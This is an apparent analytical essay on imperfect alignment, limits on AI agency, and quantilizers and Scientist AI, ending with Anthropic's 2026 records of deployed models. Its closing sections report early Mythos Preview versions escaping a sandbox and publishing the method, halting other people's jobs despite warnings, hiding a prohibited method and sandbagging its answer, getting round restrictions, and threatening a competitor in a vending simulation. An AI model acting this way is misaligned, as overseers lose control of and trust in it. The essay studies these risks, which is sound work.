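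A low average error can't rule them out either. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a chatbot that writes N answers to a question while a reward model picks its favourite. Suppose the reward model's error is again 0.02, but now as an average (the root mean square) over the answers the chatbot tends to write. All of that error could come from a single bad answer:

| How often the chatbot writes the bad answer | How far the reward model could overrate it | Answers per question | Chance that the bad answer is among them |
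|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 attempts | 0.2 | 100 | 63% |
| Once in 2,500 attempts | 1.0 | 2,500 | 63% |

In the worst case, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the average error multiplied by √N, until it reaches its maximum. If the error were at most 0.02 for every answer, the loss would never exceed 0.04, however many answers the chatbot wrote. You can't see the difference in the reward model's own scores. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the winning answer scores at least as high as a fresh one N/(N + 1) of the time, or about 99% when N is 100.

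The errors that matter most are therefore those that rank a bad option above the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies these as the errors that lead to reward hacking. It also describes a milder kind, in which a bad output gets a mediocre score and a model in training can stall near it for a while before finding something better. If every error is at most ε, no option more than 2ε worse than the best can be ranked above it.

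Developers might be able to set a varying limit on a proxy's error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a limit that can rise as a model's behaviour moves further from where it started. The model can then exploit no more error than the limit allows at the furthest point it can reach. The same proxy could therefore be safe for a model that stays close to its starting behaviour and unsafe for one that can move much further away. But somebody would have to establish the limit for a real reward model, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

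### When more optimisation stops helping

A ceiling on every error is a strong assumption. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops it and studies the case where an error can be any size but large ones are rare. Like the work on Goodhart's law that Maier and colleagues drew on, it treats an option's score as its true value plus an error. The result depends on how rare the large errors are.

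An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike bell curves, which have light ones. Suppose that true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that two proxies for it have errors with a standard deviation of 0.87. One error follows a bell curve, and the other exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. An AI picks from the options with the highest proxy scores.

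| Options the AI picks from | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| The top tenth | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The top thousandth | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| The top millionth | 3.7 | 0.03 |

The two proxies work equally well for an AI that selects mildly, so a test at that level wouldn't distinguish them. With stronger selection, results keep improving under the proxy with light-tailed errors, but nearly all the gains disappear under the one with heavy-tailed errors. This is because a very high score usually requires both a high true value and a lucky error when the tails are light, while one enormous error is enough when they are heavy.

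Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds in general when error and true value are independent. If errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, true value rises without limit as selection gets stricter. If the tails of the errors are sufficiently heavier than those of true value, true value returns to its average, so the AI does no better than if it had chosen at random. They call this second result catastrophic, but whether it is a disaster depends on what a random option is like, as it did for the agent that misjudged a few settings at random.

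Optimisation can also reduce true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that error is independent of true value, and construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where true value is low. Selecting for the score then drives true value to its minimum. But they also find that if true value and error both follow bell curves, and true value varies more than error does, stronger selection keeps raising true value even when the two are related.

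Developers often try to limit the damage from a bad proxy by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. This may not work when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then get an arbitrarily high average score while barely changing, by very occasionally producing something the proxy overrates enormously.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and an algorithm that searched for texts with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. That is encouraging, but light tails alone don't prevent heavy optimisation from lowering true quality. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall this way, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value were related. They give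 an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but only fairly ordinary options have any error, so the highest scores go to those options.

These experiments also tested only judgments of text. Agents that act in the world may receive rewards with heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose profits would occasionally be extreme. Its developers could cap the reward to remove the tail, but the agent would then receive the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

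### Differences between people

If slightly different values lead to ruin under extreme optimisation, the differences between people's values should too, a point Carlsmith develops in the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with one experience repeated endlessly, or with living in a simulation that had no contact with reality. Yudkowsky thinks either would make the future nearly worthless. By that standard, giving one of these friends unlimited power would be about as bad as giving it to an AI that wants paperclips.

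Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness with the least suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life. If any small difference in values were enough to rule out trust, nobody could trust even their own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

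One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift because the world corrects false beliefs but not values, and the same reasoning applies to people.

Jenner and Treutlein reply that human differences are mostly of the harmless kind, which are small for every outcome. Everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them. Their reply seems right about most political and personal disagreements, but it is less convincing about the two utilitarians, who would value an empty universe very differently.

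Carlsmith's own answer has more to do with power than values. People have never all wanted exactly the same things. They can live together partly because laws, incentives and checks on one another's power keep anyone from gaining absolute control. This offers limited comfort about AI, which might upset that balance of power. Having many powerful AIs instead of one would not help much if all of them were indifferent to people.

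A reader of the essay warned against taking this too far. If adding agents with different values always made us worse off, population growth would be bad for us, and each of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than one of 8 billion. That seems false. The reader accepted that people would probably fare badly if *every* powerful agent were indifferent to them, so this view is compatible with the essay's. New agents with different values can be good to live alongside as long as they don't hold nearly all the power.

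*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, AIs that are enough like people probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. Dale and Saad are less hopeful in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, arguing that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

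### Errors that people can correct

People tolerate many misalignments because they can notice the results and change course. An agent with an incomplete objective can likewise stay useful if people keep revising the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a method for doing this. At each check, the designers give the agent an objective made up of the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. Any gain on that objective is a real gain while the agent stays near its starting point, so the designers choose the attributes again before it moves too far.

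Suppose that in their content recommender, revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. An objective that contains only revenue and engagement helps at first. If the system raises those two equally and takes resources equally from the other two, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. After that, pursuing the same objective lowers the total, eventually to 14.1, unless the designers step in when it reaches 20.

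An agent that works ten times as fast needs ten times as many checks. If it might also waste resources, destroying much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the designers' only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The agent also must not stop people from changing its objective.

Greater agency weakens this case, because an unsupervised agent gets fewer checks and one with more permissions can do things that nobody can undo. The AI that hacks its sensors also prevents correction, because the people checking it see nothing wrong. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly deploy systems that produce bad results, but they worry that people will fail to notice a slow decline, or that methods that work up to some level of capability will then fail suddenly and irreversibly.

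People can also lose the ability to correct a system without any accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI is not in itself a permanent loss of control, because people may still have real authority over the decisions, other ways of making them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But growing dependence could weaken these. For example, a hospital that lets an AI plan its shifts can take the job back as long as somebody there still knows how to do it.

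An agent might also help to correct its own misalignment. *Fragility of value vs LLMs* describes an AI that wants to do whatever people want and knows that it is unsure what that is. It has a reason to find out, so its errors should shrink over time, and more capability should help. Such an AI could start out wrong about many things, but its first guess has to be good enough that it avoids killing everyone while it learns and recognises that people want it to be honest and willing to shut down.

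### The standard for people and trained animals

Ali Minai's *Bounded Alignment* sets the standard at behaviour that is acceptable almost always and to almost everyone, which is what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. Minai thinks perfect alignment is out of reach because the abilities that make an agent useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. A robot attendant in a nursing home, for example, will meet situations that nobody foresaw, so it has to set its own sub-goals, improvise and keep learning. Minai would teach an agent values in stages as its abilities grow, the way owners house-train a young dog, instead of building a powerful model first and aligning it afterwards.

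The comparison with human attendants is reasonable for one robot in one nursing home, since people make mistakes too and families accept some of them. It works less well as the number of copies and users grows. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is unacceptable and an attendant makes 100 decisions a day. A single attendant will do something unacceptable about once every three months, but a million copies will do so 10,000 times a day. A million human attendants with the same error rate would make just as many mistakes, but the copies could all make the same mistake at once. "Almost everyone" can also leave out many more people. In a home with 50 residents it might leave out one, but the same share of a billion users is 20 million.

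The definition also leaves out severity. Under it, an attendant who is rude once and an agent that blacks out a country once could have the same record. We do consider severity when we judge people, and we ask more of an airline pilot than of a cyclist because more lives depend on the pilot.

People and animals also behave well for reasons other than their values. An owner can keep a dog on a lead, and auditors and the threat of prison can deter a dishonest accountant. Minai concedes that much of this would not carry over to AI. Future agents might out-think people, copy their own minds and keep learning for longer than a human lifetime, until their early training wears off. Minai doesn't expect testing or kill switches to control them, and suggests that if they become much more intelligent than us, we may have no more control over their attitudes than chimpanzees have over ours.

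After these concessions, the comparison supports tolerance only for agents with roughly human-scale power. For more powerful agents, human experience suggests caution, since people try not to give anyone unchecked power, however well behaved. Even minor flaws may be a problem in an AI that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can, but Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that developers don't have to build AIs like this, which would put so much weight on their values.

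Grace similarly imagines systems that reliably push towards a result, such as a tidy house, without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. Jenner and Treutlein agree that this could work for driving a car from one place to another. They doubt it could work for a goal that humanity cannot currently achieve, because a system that reliably achieved it would almost by definition have found a new way.

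## The case for limiting agency to suit the alignment available

Even if developers can't get a powerful agent's aims exactly right, they still decide how hard it pursues those aims, for how long and with what permissions. Some researchers therefore think that if alignment is going to stay imperfect, developers should limit agency to a level where the imperfections do little harm. The railway junction with 1,024 settings illustrates their reasoning. Its agent always misjudged one setting. At a power of 10 it still did almost as well as a perfectly aligned agent, but at 100 it was disastrous.

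### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues support this view with a theorem they call Goldilocks' law, which accompanies their bound on the information a safe objective needs. According to the theorem, for any amount of information about what people want, however small, there is some objective containing no more than that amount that benefits people, provided the agent pursues it gently enough.

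The agent in the theorem has a default, which is to choose at random among the ways of behaving that look best before anyone knows what this particular world is like or what people in it prefer. It can depart from the default to score higher on its objective, but it pays a penalty for doing so. It maximises

λ × (expected score on the objective) − (KL divergence from the default)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to its default, and at a very high λ the penalty hardly matters. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with λ in place of k.

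The theorem's main condition is that the default ways of behaving sometimes differ in how good they really are. If they never did, choosing between them couldn't help. To prove the theorem, Marklund and colleagues shrink people's true preferences and add random noise. With enough shrinking, the result contains as little information as you like. But the noise doesn't favour bad outcomes over good ones, so a slight push towards higher scores is, on average, a slight push towards what people want.

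This shows only that a little optimisation can beat none. To show that it also beats full-strength optimisation, we need the information bound. If that bound applies and the objective contains too little information, an agent that pursues that objective at full strength does worse than the default.

The theorem doesn't identify the right level of agency. The proof uses a very small λ, at which the gain may be tiny, and it shows only that *some* objective will help, which may not be the one the designer has. The right level can vary greatly, as it does for railway agents that each misjudge a single setting, a crash. The larger junctions have the same mix of other settings as before.

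| Settings at the junction | Expected human value at zero power | Best power | Expected human value at the best power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.67 | about 17 | 0.88 |
| About a million | 0.67 | about 40 | 0.90 |

At the smallest junction, any optimisation makes things worse. To calculate the 17 or the 40, a designer would have to know which setting the agent misjudges, and would then just correct the error. Trial and error might work where mistakes do little harm, but the average may not reveal a growing danger. At a power of 17, the agent with 1,024 settings crashes the trains 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

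The right level also depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rule of thumb for proxies with heavy-tailed errors. If a proxy's correlation with the real goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. When Kwa and colleagues simulated errors from the Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, picking the option with the highest proxy score from up to 65,536 options never raised true value much above the average. When errors are light-tailed, stronger selection can keep helping, so the best amount of optimisation could be anything from none to as much as possible.

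### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation without knowing what is wrong with the objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting system, which Taylor calls a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks at random from the best fraction, q. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q gets smaller, it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring ordinary action.

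Picking from the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. So if no action has a negative cost,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary actions

Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand causes a disaster, counted as 1 unit of harm, and the rest cause no harm. The expected harm of an ordinary action is then 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1. It reaches that bound if every disaster scores highly on its objective, because the disasters then all fall in the top 1% of actions and make up a tenth of them. A maximiser with the same objective might choose a disaster every time.

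Quantilizing works even if nobody identifies the disasters in advance. MIRI adds that, of the strategies that keep harm this low, it does best by the agent's own objective. Quantilizing also avoids the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in the usual KL penalty, because it limits how much more common each action can become, however rare it is.

The guarantee depends on how harmful ordinary actions are, though. If their average harm is 0.02 and the worst possible harm is 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a bound of 2, which is uninformative. Raising q to 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.2, but the agent then behaves more like the people it imitates. That is a serious limitation for a problem people don't know how to solve, since even the best 1% of ordinary attempts may not contain a solution.

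According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee requires that whatever the objective leaves out can make an action much worse than it looks but not much better. If it could also make actions much better, ordinary behaviour might turn out well on average only because frequent hidden benefits make up for rare hidden disasters. A quantilizer could then select the disasters and miss the benefits, and only pure imitation would have any guarantee. In the post *When to use quantilization*, Carey doubts that the requirement is met for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have complicated effects much later.

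Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed objectives. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but its objective rewarded it for being further right, so an agent trained to maximise that objective stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than full optimisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation of human players only in a game with a hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the car game and a pinball game they did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the one game where a theoretical guarantee applied.

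Long tasks are another difficulty. Suppose an agent picks each of ten steps from the better half of ordinary steps. Each step becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become 1,024 times as likely, which is a problem if the harm comes from the sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to chains of decisions and provides a reasonably fast algorithm, at least for worlds with a limited number of states. Real systems lag behind the theory. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

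A critic might also worry that a quantilizer would build a maximiser to do its work for it. MIRI replies that this is unlikely if people would hardly ever do it themselves. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its limits when it improves itself, or to pass them on to an agent it builds. It also describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning.

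### Scientist AI

A quantilizer still pursues an objective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build powerful systems that don't pursue one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an AI less dangerous, such as narrowing its knowledge, giving it fewer possible actions and limiting how far ahead it can plan. The paper's main proposal is "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions about it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

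Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build this kind of system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he gives the year's incidents with misbehaving agents as a reason to ask where such behaviour comes from. Scientist AI is based on the idea that current training produces unintended agency. Models that imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for the effects of their outputs on people.

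Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how their design would avoid both. To discourage imitation, it labels most of the training text as statements people made. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The training data records that the company made the statement, and the model must judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

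To avoid rewarding influence, the developers train the model, which they call the Predictor, on a fixed set of data and never adjust it based on what happens when people use its answers. If they instead rewarded it for election forecasts that came true, it might learn to publish forecasts that swayed voters. The proposed training does not reward swaying voters. The model can still predict what an agent would do, or what its own forecast would cause, just as a criminologist can predict a burglary without wanting to commit one.

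Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They consider harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. In simplified notation, the bound is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that could fit the training objective equally well, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument is that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

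The result only states precisely what would have to be true. Nobody has measured R or C for a large model, and C would be large if training favoured dangerous Predictors for some other reason. The paper lists what the method for labelling text must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, or harm that the available data gives no reason to expect.

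### Measuring and capping agency

Boddy and Joseph share the motive behind Scientist AI but want to keep some of the benefits of agents. They would measure agency on three scales: how rigidly a system sticks to its preferences, how much it does without asking for guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose training probes to detect each trait in a model's internal activity, then adjusting that activity to strengthen or weaken the trait. An operator could use these "agency sliders" to make a research assistant work quite independently but readily change course when its user objects.

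A regulator could then require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, and set stricter limits on agency for riskier industries. Insurers could charge more to cover more agentic systems. For risks to society as a whole, Boddy and Joseph suggest a hard ceiling on agency for all developers.

They acknowledge that the approach still needs testing. A legal limit requires a score that is comparable across systems, and existing measures don't provide one. MEG, for example, rises with the length of the task. Adjusting a slider may also change traits other than the one on its label, as happened when Gupta and colleagues strengthened the internal activity linked to refusing. Until someone solves these problems, limits on scope, such as a rule that an agent may not send payments, will be much easier to enforce.

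### The pull towards agency

The most obvious objection is commercial. An AI that books flights is worth more to most customers than one that estimates the probability of delays. Bengio and colleagues themselves call today's generalist agents "undeniably useful" and observe that the leading companies are focused on building them. Marklund and colleagues concede that limiting an AI's capability also limits the value it can produce, and much of the hope for superintelligence is that it will do things people don't know how to do. A company that holds back will probably lose customers to one that doesn't.

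Bengio and colleagues reply that much of the value doesn't require agency. They think a Scientist AI could speed up research by proposing theories and choosing informative experiments for people to run. It could also make agents safer by estimating the harm a proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk is too high. In the example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences before the patch is installed. This would give companies a reason to buy a Scientist AI, but as an addition to their agents. They would still have an incentive to build agents, so a strict limit would probably have to bind every competitor, as Boddy and Joseph's ceiling is meant to do.

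A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for which of a thousand actions would be most likely to raise a company's profits, carry out the best one, report the result and repeat. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the predictor has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this. They argue that any agency should come from code that people can read and check, with the Predictor acting as a guardrail.

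That is an improvement over a goal hidden in a neural network, but the guardrail can still make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If a program proposes 10,000 different harmful actions, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Each error may be an isolated accident of the kind the safety argument does not cover, but a program that keeps searching until something passes will tend to find such errors. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to other work.

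A non-agentic system can also help people do harm. An honest predictor could accurately tell a terrorist which method of making a weapon would work. The guardrail is supposed to help here too, since it treats giving an answer as an action with consequences and can withhold it. But someone who controlled the whole system could remove the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantees. Agents share this weakness. An agent perfectly aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense would also help a terrorist operator, and might carry out the attack itself.

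### Better aligned, or only less of an agent

A quantilizer's aims stay the same when it is made more cautious. It ranks actions in the same order at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.001, so its objective is equally close to what people want. It is safer at 0.1 because it pursues that objective less forcefully. That may well make it better aligned on the record reading of "mostly aligned", but on the aims reading it is only less of an agent.

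Scientist AI is harder to place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls its safety bet "architectural" because it depends on directing growing capability into explanation instead of agency. If the design works, the Predictor, like Ngo's calculator, has no aims to assess. It could still be very well aligned in the behavioural sense, since its training is meant to produce the honest, well-calibrated answers people want.

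The distinction matters most when people consider relaxing the limits. A good record at q = 0.1 is little evidence of safety at q = 0.001, where the bound on harm is a hundred times weaker. Similarly, years of honest forecasts wouldn't show that a program built around the Predictor had a good goal. If people could tell that an agent's aims matched their own, that agent would be a much better candidate for more freedom.

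Bengio doesn't necessarily see the limits as permanent. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) presents non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents, and one planned use of Scientist AI is to research how to build them. On that plan, limiting agency allows time to improve alignment. How much time depends on whether companies and governments are willing to hold back while more agentic systems are on sale.

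## What the records of deployed models show

Developers already release imperfectly aligned agents, and the records of those agents offer a partial test of these positions. The most striking case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far on almost everything the company could measure. Anthropic also thinks it probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

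### The mountain guide

To explain how both can be true, Anthropic compares a careful, seasoned mountain guide with a careless novice. The seasoned guide may put clients in more danger, because people hire that guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous places, where the added danger can outweigh the extra care.

Anthropic gives three reasons a more capable model might be like the seasoned guide. It can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It often uses complex tools in ways that most users wouldn't think of, so a casual look at its work is less likely to reveal a problem. And because it usually does well, people have good reason to give it more freedom and check on it less.

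The last of these is about scope, which people control. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview more widely than earlier models, often with more permissions and less human contact. They could have limited it to easier work, but then they would have had little reason to use a better model.

Nearly all the serious incidents involved early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a computer with restricted internet access and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

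Not all of these were slips. One early version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. It didn't report this, and reasoned that it should avoid making its final answer too accurate. Still, Anthropic is fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. If that is right, the flaw resembles the incomplete objectives in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and permissions and side effects are the attributes that got too little weight.

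The clearest complaint from staff about the final version was that it kept trying when it should have stopped and waited for a person. It is hard to say whether this is a flaw of alignment or of agency, because persistence is part of agency and in these cases it was also the misbehaviour. Making the model give up more easily would improve its record even if it gave no more weight to permissions than before.

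### Rates and what they are rates of

Anthropic reports how often Mythos Preview misbehaved in several settings.

| Behaviour | Rate | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions inside the company |
| Breaking a rule and then concealing it (early versions) | Under 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Trying to get round network limits during training | About 0.05% | Training episodes |
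| Gaining extra access when blocked during training | About 0.2% | Training episodes |
| Destructive action in a test designed to tempt the model | 0.3% | Simulated tasks |

A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds of them, so a rate per completion will look lower than a rate per task. The model also has a reason to misbehave more often in some settings than in others. In ordinary use, it most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed or when a bug blocked its work. The 0.01% figure therefore partly reflects how rarely the model met an obstacle. The same model would likely have a higher rate in a tightly restricted environment, on tasks that need more access than it has.

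Long tasks can turn a low rate per step into a high one per task. Suppose the chance of a failure is 1 in 10,000 at each step. If steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

which is about 1% for 100 steps and 63% for 10,000. A model that moved from the shorter task to the longer one would go from failing rarely to failing more often than not, with no change in its propensity.

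In practice, an agent's errors tend to cluster within a run. If failures came in bursts of ten but still averaged one per 10,000-step run, only about 10% of runs would contain any, and each of those would usually contain about ten. Clustering is better for someone who can discard a spoiled run and start again, but worse for someone whose systems can survive one mistake but not ten.

### Expected harm

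Failure rates also don't measure how much damage each failure does. If an older model fails once in 1,000 tasks and does 1 unit of damage each time, while a newer one fails once in 10,000 tasks but does 50 units each time, the newer model does five times as much damage per task on average.

| | Chance of failure per task | Damage per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
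| Newer model | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 |

The newer model fails a tenth as often as the older one but does five times as much harm per task on average. If people also gave it three times as many tasks, its total expected harm would be fifteen times the older one's. The two would be equally harmful per task if the newer model's failures each did 10 times as much damage as the older one's.

By the same arithmetic, if each new model's failures do ten times as much damage as the last one's, failures must become ten times rarer to keep expected harm per task the same. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, similarly says that a much more capable model that misbehaved as rarely as Mythos Preview would probably pose more risk, so the company must speed up its safety work to keep risk low.

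These damage figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. Anthropic reports that reckless actions were rarer with Mythos Preview than with earlier models but tended to have more dramatic consequences. It attributes the larger number of incidents to the model's wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in early versions. The company had also improved its monitoring after the previous model, which may have raised the count.

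### The models of 2026

Anthropic publishes a rating of "alignment risk" as well as its test results. It explains that a model can cause harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. The company therefore separately assesses how likely the model is to make such an attempt and how likely Anthropic's monitoring and security are to stop it.

The rating covers only actions that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model to an outside computer. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. A model that deleted customers' files every day because it misunderstood their instructions could still get a very low rating.

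The table below follows these ratings from Mythos Preview to July 2026. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2. The later entries come from three Anthropic reports, each titled *System Card* (2026). One is for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and also covers Opus 4.8, and the other two are for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public.

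| Model | Measured behaviour | Stated alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** (April) | Best so far on nearly every measure; tried to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| **Opus 4.8** (by June) | About level with Mythos 5 overall; fewer destructive actions than either Mythos model | Same as Mythos Preview's |
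| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** (June) | Slightly behind Mythos Preview; got round restrictions about as often | Same as Mythos Preview's |
| **Sonnet 5** (June) | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures; behind recent Opus and Mythos models | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| **Opus 5** (July) | Best score on the main automated audit; got round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 | Very low |

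Mythos Preview was better aligned than earlier models on nearly every measure, but its stated risk was higher. Sonnet 5 was also better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but got a higher risk rating than earlier Sonnet models. Although it was less aligned than the recent Opus and Mythos models, Anthropic concluded that it added little to overall risk because it was much less capable. In tests, it almost never managed to carry out a forbidden task without a monitor noticing.

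This fits the view that misalignment matters less in a weak agent, but the ratings are poor evidence for it. They are Anthropic's own judgments, and the company assumed that a more capable model is riskier. The ratings are based on the mountain guide argument, so they can't confirm it. They are also coarse. Anthropic rates Mythos 5's alignment risk as "low" in the summary of its system card and "very low" in the main text.

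A test of destructive behaviour provides more direct evidence. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as changing a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let several models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its destructive actions tended to affect more, such as a shared database rather than code on one machine.

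The magnification view predicts this pattern of similar propensity and greater damage. However, Mythos 5 is only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, and it was also somewhat more likely to go beyond what the user had asked for. Its actions may have had a wider impact because it was worse at staying within a task, which would be a difference in alignment. The impact scores also came from another AI model, which rated each session from 0 to 10, so they can't be converted into units of harm like those in the example above.

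Opus 4.8 was destructive less often than either Mythos model, perhaps partly because it gives up sooner. In a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, it achieved a 33-fold speedup on average, compared with 51-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It typically stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Opus 4.8 had the ability but was less goal-directed in using it.

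One test can't show that this is why Opus 4.8 deleted fewer files. Persistence may not even be a single trait, since people who tried Mythos 5 complained that it stopped early on some complex tasks, although it pushed past restrictions on other tasks. But the rate of destructive actions alone can't show whether a model respects limits or just doesn't try as hard.

Opus 5 had the best score on Anthropic's audit, yet it tried to get round restrictions in real use about as often as Mythos 5. The two results are compatible because the audit also covers many other kinds of behaviour, including helping users with harmful requests. Both models' rates are given only as "under 0.01%", which could hide a large difference, but these figures show no sign that the better audit score meant fewer attempts to get round restrictions.

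Comparing scores across reports is risky because the tests change. In the audit, one AI model probes another in simulated situations and a judge model scores the results. Anthropic used about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview and about 1,450 for Mythos 5, with different investigator and judge models. Anthropic warns that the scores depend partly on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The company runs older models through each new version of the audit, so rankings within a report are more reliable than trends across reports.

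### What outside testers found

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, ran an early version of Mythos Preview in a game called Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents run competing vending machines for a year and are told that only the most profitable will continue to operate. According to Anthropic, this version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that it hadn't paid for. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did neither, although both scored worse than Mythos Preview in most of Anthropic's own tests. Andon Labs didn't get to test the final version, which may behave better.

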